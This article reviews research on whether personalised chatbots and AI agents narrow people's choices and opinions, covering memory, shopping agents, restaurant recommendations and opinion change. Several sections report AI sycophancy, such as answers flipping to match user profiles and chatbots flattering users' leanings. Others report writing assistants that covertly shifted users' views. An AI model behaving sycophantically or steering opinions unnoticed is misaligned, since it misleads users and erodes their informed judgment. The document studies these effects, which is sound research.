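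The study is small, and the researchers asked most questions only once per user and method, so some differences must be due to chance. Word overlap averaged 0.23 between the Republican user's answers through memory and through custom instructions, about the same as the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic users' answers through memory. The researchers also asked for exactly three items in several questions, so those lists could not become shorter. The results suggest that people with different politics may receive different suggestions, but not that either group receives a smaller range.

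The range does shrink if the chatbot presents only the user's side of a question. One cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or candour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of sycophancy and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or challenge.

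In three collections of human ratings of the kind developers use for training, raters preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In one collection, however, the margin was 23.4 points for mistaken moral claims. Human ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, but these data don't support the idea that raters generally prefer flattery. AI judges may also be a source of sycophancy. A small model trained with scoring guides that stressed values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with guides that stressed the opposite.

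User profiles had a larger effect. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to get a chatbot to agree with a particular invented user, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the matching profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. This fits the MemBubble results, in which a user's taste had more influence when a memory system singled it out than when it was part of a long history.

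Wang and colleagues report a much larger increase in sycophancy, partly because they used a broader measure. For questions of opinion, their AI judge scored how far each personalised answer had moved from a general one towards the user's preferences, so the score can include reasonable adaptation. But when they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8 per cent of the answers switched sides. A user who wanted to weigh up both options would have seen a case for only one.

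### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Whether people follow a personalised chatbot's advice more readily is a separate question. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about relationships, on topics such as personal boundaries and preparing for a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. One kept no information between sessions, another received a summary of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. People in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot seemed to know them.

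Personalisation did not make people more willing to take advice. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on that day's advice. After the first session, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the questionnaire group than in the control group. Memory can't explain the memory group's lower ratings, because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to use personal information, which may have made their advice less appealing. Willingness then rose in all three groups, faster in the questionnaire group than in the control group, but not detectably faster in the memory group. The researchers did not check whether anyone acted on the advice.

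The study's one measure of behaviour came at the end, when participants listed uses for a paperclip and could borrow suggestions from an AI assistant, some of them impossible. On average, the memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more impossible ones. This result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons, so it needs repeating. If it holds, people who have used a chatbot that remembers them may rely more on a chatbot's ideas, and the variety of those ideas would matter more.

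Chatbot use might also narrow the range of people someone turns to. Participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice at the end of the experiment than at the start. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

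The personalised chatbots in this experiment also had instructions to vary the personal details they used instead of fixating on one. Many of the problems in the tests of models' answers arise when a model keeps returning to a single preference, so people might respond differently to a chatbot without those instructions.

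## Do people end up with narrower choices when a chatbot chooses for them?

They can, but the kind of narrowing depends on how much the chatbot knows about them. In the most direct experiment, an agent with no information about its user picked popular items, which made people's choices more alike. When the agent had information about its user, it picked less popular items, from a slightly narrower range. Both results varied considerably with how the agent chose. Audits of AI shopping agents and restaurant recommendations also find that many options never come up, but most of these audits have no human choices for comparison.

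### Pages that people already liked

Matz and colleagues ran two studies of delegation. The first used data from 1,000 American Facebook users who had shared their profiles with a research project between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 pages they followed, such as those of musicians or newspapers, and arranged them in 50 random pairs. GPT-4o then picked one page from each pair. The generic agent received only the two names and a request to recommend one. The personalised agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

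The researchers measured distinctiveness and two kinds of breadth. Topical breadth is how evenly a user's pages are spread across categories such as music and sport. To measure psychological breadth, they averaged the personality scores of each page's followers and calculated how much these averages varied across a user's pages. A list of pages that all appeal to extraverts would score low on psychological breadth.

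| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Topical breadth | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Psychological breadth | +0.12 | −0.09 |

*Difference from random picks, in standard deviations, from Matz and colleagues.*

These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.21 means the generic agent's average list was less distinctive than about 58 per cent of the random ones. Personalisation removed more than half of that loss of distinctiveness but narrowed users' range of topics further.

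The study's design limited the size of the effects because each user already followed both pages in every pair, so the agent could not introduce anything new or lead anyone away from their existing tastes. The study also compared the agent's choices with random picks rather than with people's own choices. Someone who had to choose between Beyoncé and a page called "Grilling Out" might well pick Beyoncé too. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o favoured the more popular part of each person's tastes, but not that the person would have chosen differently.

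### Films, books and podcasts

In the second study, 348 participants each browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items per catalogue. A generic agent and a personalised agent, both running GPT-5 mini, then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. The generic agent had no information about the participant. The personalised agent had a 20-line description of the participant that another model had written from their past messages to ChatGPT.

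The generic agent's lists were less distinctive than people's own by 2.20 standard deviations. If people's scores followed a bell curve, the agent's average list would be less distinctive than almost 99 per cent of theirs. But its lists were broader, by 0.29 standard deviations on both measures of breadth. (The researchers had no personality data for the items, so they measured psychological breadth by how much the embeddings of the items' descriptions differed.) Real people have favourites, whereas it is sensible to spread a dozen films over several genres when choosing for nobody in particular.

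The personalised agent's lists were *more* distinctive than people's own, by 0.74 standard deviations. Their psychological breadth was 0.18 lower, and their topical breadth was about the same. In June 2026, CBS News quoted Matz as saying that AI "homogenizes decisions" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). In the version of the paper that Matz and colleagues released in August, that describes the generic agent much better than the personalised one.

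The distinctiveness scores are based on existing popularity on services such as the book website Goodreads, so they do not measure how much participants' lists overlap. The generic agent received the same request for every participant, apart from the number of items, so its lists probably overlapped heavily, and the score may understate how alike they were. The personalised agent's higher score means only that it chose less popular titles. These were unusually easy to find in the catalogues, because the researchers had asked for a mix of mainstream and niche items.

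Participants who made unusual or varied choices were generally no more likely than other participants to get unusual or varied lists from their personalised agents. The exception was an agent given the participant's actual choices from the same catalogue.

Rearranging a catalogue had little effect. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the items in random order, in an order ChatGPT chose for a general audience, or in an order it tailored to them. Choices were nearly the same in all three groups, except that people with the tailored order chose slightly more popular items than people with the random one. However, all 150 items remained available, and that is few enough to browse. A chatbot that replies with three titles doesn't show the rest, which may help explain the narrower searches in Allu and Kagan's ticket experiment.

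### One choice at a time

Matz and colleagues also varied what the agent knew and whether it picked all the items at once or one by one.

| What the agent knew | Distinctiveness | Topical breadth | Psychological breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.20 → −2.44 | +0.29 → −0.80 | +0.29 → −0.15 |
| Description from ChatGPT messages | +0.74 → +0.57 | −0.02 → −0.16 | −0.18 → −0.42 |
| The participant's own selections | −0.20 → +0.49 | −0.04 → −1.58 | −0.29 → −1.04 |
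| Both description and selections | +0.69 → +0.71 | −0.02 → −0.83 | +0.03 → −0.65 |

*Difference from people's own choices, in standard deviations, when the agent picked all items at once → one at a time. Differences of 0.04 or less are not statistically significant. From Matz and colleagues.*

Choosing one item at a time reduced breadth for every agent and turned the generic agent's gain into a loss. The generic agent may have lost breadth because, at each step, it received the remaining items but no record of its earlier picks, so it could not choose a comedy to balance several thrillers. The agents that knew the participant's selections had a record that the researchers updated with each new pick, so a science-fiction film on the list may have given them another reason to choose science fiction.

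The researchers conclude that selecting items one by one worsens the loss of both distinctiveness and breadth. In their figures, however, the agent that knew only the participant's selections became more distinctive with this method, moving from 0.20 below people's own choices to 0.49 above them. Its comparison with people is uneven, because it had to choose items that the participant had not already taken. If participants took the best-known films, the agent was left with less popular ones.

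One-by-one selection is probably closer to everyday use, since people usually ask for a film when they want to watch one. But real users would also turn down suggestions or say they were in the mood for something different, which participants could not do here. Nor did anyone have to watch, read or listen to what the agents chose. The researchers acknowledge that the study lacked this back-and-forth and tested only OpenAI's models. Although they describe breadth as something that unfolds over time, each participant made all their choices in one session. The results therefore show how an agent's list differs from a person's, but not whether that person's tastes would narrow after months of letting an agent choose.

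### Telling an agent what one wants

Users might avoid some of this narrowing by giving better instructions, but many find their preferences hard to describe. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Using Claude Opus 4.5, they tested how well each kind of information predicted the same people's choices in 13 new pairs. An agent given the past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and one given the written instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. Two past choices were as useful as the average set of instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. When participants decided which agent should act for them, they picked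 the more accurate one no more often than chance.

Past choices seem to be a good way to tell an agent what someone likes, but in the film, book and podcast study they led to the largest losses of breadth when the agent chose one item at a time. The comparison is loose, since lotteries have no genres and Ellis and Huang did not measure variety. Still, an agent that gets each choice right could produce a narrow collection. For someone who watches a comedy every third week, a thriller may be the most likely choice on any one evening, so the agent might never choose a comedy.

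In a survey of 289 American adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that respondents generally preferred to let AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final say. This would let users reject a poor choice, but it would not show them the options the AI had left out.

### What AI agents buy

Shopping agents already buy things for people. To see what they choose, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, with eight products in each of eight categories, copied from Amazon listings. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something that would suit "a typical person", and shuffled the products' positions between trials.

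If the agents had chosen evenly, each product would have had 12.5 per cent of sales. Claude bought one particular Fitbit watch in 45 per cent of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25 per cent. None of them bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. Purchases were therefore concentrated in some categories, but the products bought most often differed between models.

The researchers then randomly varied prices, ratings, badges and other features to find out what drove these choices. They used a standard model in which the probability of buying product $j$ is

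$$P_j=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where $U_j$ adds up the agent's weights for the product's price, rating, number of reviews, badges and position on the page. Gemini's weight for an "Overall Pick" badge was 1.897, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{1.897}$, or about 6.7. A product with a 10 per cent chance of selection would rise to 43 per cent with the badge. The same badge would raise it to 24 per cent with Claude and 20 per cent with GPT-4.1.

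Everyone who gives the same model the same instructions gets an agent that puts the same weight on factors such as price and reviews. Human shoppers differ in how much they care about these factors, so their purchases would probably spread over more products even if their average weights matched the agent's. The agents' average sensitivity to price was in fact similar to estimates for people.

The agents' choices also depended on where a product appeared on the page. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as one in the bottom right corner. This bias spread purchases across products because the researchers shuffled their positions, but it would concentrate purchases in a shop that showed every agent the same page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the model's preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted many purchases to other products,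 so a new release could redirect a large number of shoppers at once.

When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, although some position bias remained. The experiment did not include human shoppers, and its models are now more than a year old. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews this and other early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, and notes that researchers have barely explored the consequences for markets.

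An assistant can also influence purchases without making them. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), written by employees of the company Scrunch AI, linked people's browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After an assistant recommended a brand to users who had shown no recent interest in it, the share searching for that brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the share visiting its website rose by 2.4 points. A passing mention had less than half as much effect. If assistants recommend the same few brands, these effects are large enough to change what people look at, but the study did not measure whether people considered fewer brands in total.

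### Which places, brands and experts get recommended

Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compared AI recommendations with an almost complete list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and conducted the study. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, answered 96 questions from imagined visitors, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café or a couple planning a date.

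In 2,208 answers, the assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, the figure was 72.6 per cent. If the assistants had spread their 9,791 recommendations at random, only about 13 per cent of venues would have received none. But few visitors would want a restaurant picked at random, and Pitenin gives no comparable figure for people using guidebooks or online maps.

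Visitors who followed the assistants' recommendations would end up at many different venues. The most recommended venue received 1.9 per cent of recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5 per cent. Any two assistants shared about 10 to 14 of their 20 most recommended venues, and the same assistant often gave a different list when asked the same question again. Venues with their own website, listed prices and many reviews were more likely to appear. Higher star ratings had no detectable link with whether a venue appeared, but among the venues in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to be listed first.

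Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested whether missing knowledge alone explains why models leave out some restaurants. They gave five models lists of 100 real venues in each of 304 American neighbourhoods and asked for ten recommendations for each of 320 user profiles. On average, a model never recommended 41.5 per cent of the venues on a list, whatever the user's age, income, sex or home area. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the model had been given the names.

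All five models also left out the same 18.8 per cent of venues, compared with the 2.0 per cent expected if their omissions were independent. If the models were given each list in the same order, a shared position bias could account for part of this agreement. The result is compatible with the differences between assistants in Bali, since two assistants can recommend different venues most often and still leave out many of the same ones.

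The models' recommendations favoured smaller businesses more than people's own visits do. Models can leave out many restaurants and still recommend the biggest chains less often than people visit them. Chen and colleagues simulated what would happen if a tenth of restaurant visits followed the recommendations. The average independent restaurant gained about $14,000 a year and the average McDonald's lost about $42,000. The simulation probably overstates the shift away from chains, because it treats all visits alike, including quick stops for coffee or a burger that few people would ask a chatbot about.

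User profiles made recommendations differ between groups. Given the same lists, the models sent users in the highest income group to venues where customers spent more than twice as much as at the venues suggested to the lowest income group. When every user had the same generous budget, a gap of about $13 per transaction remained, so the difference came partly from the models predicting different preferences for rich and poor users.

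Audits of other kinds of recommendations have found varying degrees of concentration. Pitenin cites a study by Spennemann in which a model repeatedly recommended about five of roughly 2,000 German Christmas markets. He also cites one by Żatuchin that found only moderate concentration among 50 brands, with models agreeing on the top brand 41.6 per cent of the time. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), GPT's ten most recommended cities for a weekend away were nine American ones and Barcelona, and Gemini's were all American. Those cities might suit an American user, but the models also favoured American universities more than an international ranking did.

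A likely cause is that famous options appear more often in the training text. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026), a review of travel recommendation, argues that language models may make popular sights even more popular because so much web text is about those sights. Something similar may happen to scholars. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites research by Barolo and colleagues in which models asked for top experts in physics favoured senior, highly cited researchers. Citations are one reasonable sign of expertise, so this preference is a problem mainly for users who need a specialist or a newer researcher.

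### Whom people confide in

A chatbot can also become one of the options. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

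| Conversation topics | Chose a chatbot, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

*From Shi and colleagues.*

People who used ChatGPT every day but kept to non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences, so daily use did not by itself cause a change. After adjustment for earlier preferences, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and just over twice as high in the open-ended group. Only the personal group's fall in the share choosing a human differed significantly from the non-personal group's.

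This looks more like substitution than narrowing. Participants chose an average of 1.08 of two options, a chatbot and a human, both before and after the trial. The survey did not ask how many friends or relatives they confided in, so it can't show whether that number fell.

The trial has other weaknesses. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed only the 981 who completed enough of it. The groups differed at the start, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group and 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group chose a chatbot. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups of similar size, so people less keen on chatbots may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. The adjustment for earlier preferences only partly corrects for this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and participants reported what they would prefer, not whom they actually talked to.

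In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to a human also shifted preferences, as people who had first asked for an AI but got a human were more likely to choose a human next time than those who had asked for an AI and got one.

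## Do conversations with chatbots pull people's opinions together?

Conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions, but they don't reliably bring those opinions closer together. In a broad experiment on decisions, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer after talking to an ordinary chatbot. A larger study of policy opinions found no convergence, and chatbots that researchers set to flatter users made attitudes more extreme. Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of a single conversation.

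### Shift and spread

A chatbot can persuade people without making their opinions more alike. Suppose three people hold opinions of 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbot's answers correspond to a 6.

| What happens | Opinions afterwards | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 2.45 |
| Uniform shift: everyone rises by 1 | 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 2.45 |
| Convergence on the model's view: everyone moves a fifth of the way to 6 | 2.8, 5.2, 7.6 | 5.2 | 1.96 |
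| Movement to the centre: everyone moves a fifth of the way to 5 | 2.6, 5, 7.4 | 5 | 1.96 |
| Reinforcement: everyone moves a fifth further from 5 | 1.4, 5, 8.6 | 5 | 2.94 |

The uniform shift moves the average most and leaves the spread as it was. More generally, if everyone moves a share $w$ of the way towards a view $m$, a person with opinion $x_i$ ends up at

$$x_i'=x_i+w\,(m-x_i)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sigma'=(1-w)\,\sigma$$

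The new spread does not depend on $m$, so a model with an extreme view would homogenise opinion as much as a moderate one if people moved the same share of the way towards it. Researchers therefore need to measure the average as well as the spread to tell whether people are converging on the model's view or moving to the centre.

The formula also assumes that everyone hears the same view. If a chatbot argues for whatever each user already thinks, there is no single $m$, and opinions can stay where they are or move apart.

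### Assistants that favour one side

Some of the clearest evidence of influence comes from writing assistants that researchers deliberately biased. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant whose suggestions argued either that it was good or that it was bad. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

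Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, an AI assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. A separate group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

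The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task so they could see how far each person moved. Participants who used the assistant again shifted towards its side, while the control group did not. Telling people about the bias before or after the task made no difference. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks or months, or whether repeated use would add to it.

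Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would change the average opinion, but not necessarily how much opinions vary. Opinions can converge on a model's view only if the assistants people use lean the same way. In the 2023 experiment, some people had an assistant that praised social media and others had one that criticised it, so the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions.

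There is some evidence that they do. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Paul Röttger and others that found political biases to be highly correlated across models. A bias can reach users' writing even if the developer didn't intend it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that language models consistently changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the meaning. But a slight, unintended slant may move people much less than suggestions written to support one side.

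A one-sided chatbot reduces the spread of opinions only if it moves people who disagree with it more than people who agree. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in Britain talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as higher taxes on the rich or spending on space exploration. They randomly set the chatbot to argue for or against. On average, opinions moved about 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side on a five-point scale, and people who had started on the other side moved further than those who already agreed.

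Part of this difference may be regression to the mean. Someone who happened to give unusually critical answers before the conversation would tend to give milder ones afterwards, whatever the chatbot said. But regression to the mean can't explain the average shift, which was towards whichever side the chatbot had been set to take.

A single answer can have a similar effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers set the AI to agree with participants on exactly half of the opinion questions. After reading its answers, participants agreed with it 65.2 per cent of the time. Across factual and opinion questions, they switched to the AI's side in 21.0 per cent of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1 per cent. If a model gave everyone the same answer to a question that divided the public evenly, a shift like this would produce a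 clear majority for that answer.

### Ordinary conversations about policy

Most people talk to chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade them. In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues told six models not to reveal their names and gave them almost no other instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant spent an average of about ten minutes discussing one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Half the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting and climate policy.

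After the conversations, about 44 per cent of participants said their views had changed. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the ten-point scale for general policy questions and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and include the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice.

To check the direction of the opinion changes, the researchers compared the average change on each proposal with the change on the same proposal in earlier deliberative polls. Where the polls had raised support, the chatbots tended to raise it too. The relationship was significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01) and held within political parties and among people with different starting views, but it did not appear in the control group.

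The six models had similar effects, though participants rated DeepSeek's conversations well and GPT-5's poorly on most counts. The effects differed significantly on only one topic, targets for cutting emissions, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for testing 12 topics. The similar effects suggest that people who use different chatbots may still move in the same direction. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

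In the chatbot conversations, opinions moved in a common direction, but their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 (not significantly more than in the control group, p = 0.07). In the polls, the standard deviation had fallen and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points. That gap hardly changed in the chatbot conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than fellow citizens who disagree, but they did not test this. A duller explanation is also possible. If $d_i$ is the change in person $i$'s opinion, then

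$$\sigma'^2=\sigma^2+\operatorname{Var}(d)+2\operatorname{Cov}(x,d)$$

The covariance is positive if people with high scores tend to move up and those with low scores tend to move down, which is reinforcement. It is negative if they tend to move towards each other. Even when it is zero, the spread rises because people change their minds by different amounts. If opinions have a standard deviation of 3, and the changes have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to where people started, the spread becomes $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. That rise of 0.16 is slightly larger than the one in DeliberationBench, so a rise of 0.1, even if real, is weak evidence of polarisation.

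### Opposite leanings in everyday decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the most direct test of whether an ordinary chatbot makes people's opinions more alike. They recruited 1,510 Americans, who each did ten of 30 tasks from behavioural economics. For example, participants divided money between savings and a stock market fund, decided how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

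For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as giving the stranger a lot or a little. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or to talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning.

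The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Talking to it still brought people's choices closer together. The average choices of the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the conversation reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and was at least marginally significant in ten. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed marginally significant divergence.

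Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82.3 per cent wrongly expected the chatbot to push the groups apart, but the survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before asking.

The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the convergence. About 77 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's side, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no change. Sycophancy therefore reduces convergence, but even this exaggerated version did not widen the gap.

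Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the conversations brought people's opinions closer together by giving them information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made choices more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. People converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments, but convergence was unrelated to how long they chatted. Users who expect praise may also discount it and treat a lukewarm response as a warning. If so, sycophancy misleads people only when there is more of it than they are used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

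The researchers found no significant difference in the effect between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and non-moral ones. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to questions with a right answer, where agreement is simply a sign of learning. But the tasks were mostly unfamiliar problems with small stakes, such as how much to pay for a signal about a coin toss, and few people have firm or partisan opinions on such problems.

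It is also unclear what position people were converging on. On average across 30 tasks, those who leaned towards the higher option moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and those who leaned towards the lower one moved up by 0.10. These averages could reflect movement to the centre, but they could also arise if the chatbot pulled everyone up in some tasks and down in others.

The results conflict less with DeliberationBench than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups, which can shrink even if opinions within each group become more varied. The nearest equivalent in DeliberationBench is the gap between the parties, but party predicts someone's view of a proposal less accurately than their own stated leaning does. The subject probably matters too, since Conlon and Schwardmann note that Steve Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they tested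 standard models on four highly polarised political issues.

### One-sided questions and agreeable answers

Users who ask one-sided questions can get one-sided answers even when the chatbot isn't sycophantic. Oleg Urminsky of Chicago Booth describes experiments on this "narrow search effect" in *Should AI Disagree with You?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026). People who think caffeine is healthy are more likely to search for its benefits, and those who think it's harmful are more likely to search for its risks. Each search brings up mostly what the person asked for, so their beliefs change less than they would after a balanced search. Most participants said they wanted to understand the subject better, not to confirm what they thought.

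Urminsky found much the same effect with Google and with ChatGPT, so it is not unique to chatbots. Google gives a list of pages to choose from, while ChatGPT typically wrote about three paragraphs on the side the user had asked about and ended with a brief caveat about the other. The caveat did not change the result. The effect disappeared when Microsoft's Bing, which then used AI to rewrite searches, changed a question about why nuclear energy is dangerous into one about its risks and benefits.

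Chatbots can inform people about politics as well as internet search does. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain research political topics with one tool or the other, and measured their knowledge before and after. Gains in knowledge don't show whether people's opinions converged, though, because two people can both learn true facts that favour their own side.

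Sycophancy adds to the problem because the chatbot may favour the user's side even when the question is neutral. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats it as a bias in which evidence people see. Suppose a user favours a hypothesis $h^*$, and the chatbot chooses examples as if $h^*$ were true. Against a rival hypothesis $h'$, each example changes the logarithm of the user's odds by an average of

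$$\sum_d p(d\mid h^*)\,\ln\frac{p(d\mid h^*)}{p(d\mid h')}$$

where $d$ stands for the possible examples. This is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Someone who takes the examples for a fair sample will therefore tend to become more confident, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

For instance, suppose a user believes that 80 per cent of a company's customers are satisfied, and the alternative is that 50 per cent are. If the chatbot picks reviews so that 80 per cent are favourable, each review adds 0.19 on average to the log odds of the user's belief, and ten reviews typically multiply the odds by about seven. Another user, who thinks that only 20 per cent are satisfied, would become just as confident in that belief after ten reviews picked so that 20 per cent are favourable. The only mistake either user makes is to trust the chatbot's selection.

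The paper tested the idea by having people try to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Among 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations). Randomly chosen sequences, by contrast, showed people examples that fitted the true rule but not their own guess. The task had no political or personal content.

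Most of the evidence on political subjects comes from chatbots with exaggerated traits. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain of those attitudes. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The issues included gun control and abortion (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). A one-sided choice of facts caused the effect on attitudes, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. People also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they may not notice when a chatbot presents only their own side.

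Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments on personal conflicts, with more than 2,400 participants, that compared sycophantic models with critical or non-sycophantic ones. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the sycophantic AI in this research left people less willing to repair a relationship. This shows that the style of the answer matters, but without a group that used no AI, we can't tell whether talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people more or less set in their views than thinking alone.

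### Do users choose the chatbots that agree with them?

Chatbots would be more likely to reinforce people's opinions if people sought out chatbots that agreed with them and developers met that demand. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot that argued for their own side as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than one that argued against them. They also rated it as more persuasive, even though it changed their opinions less. The experiment assigned chatbots at random, but people who choose the chatbot they like best outside the experiment would avoid the one most likely to change their minds.

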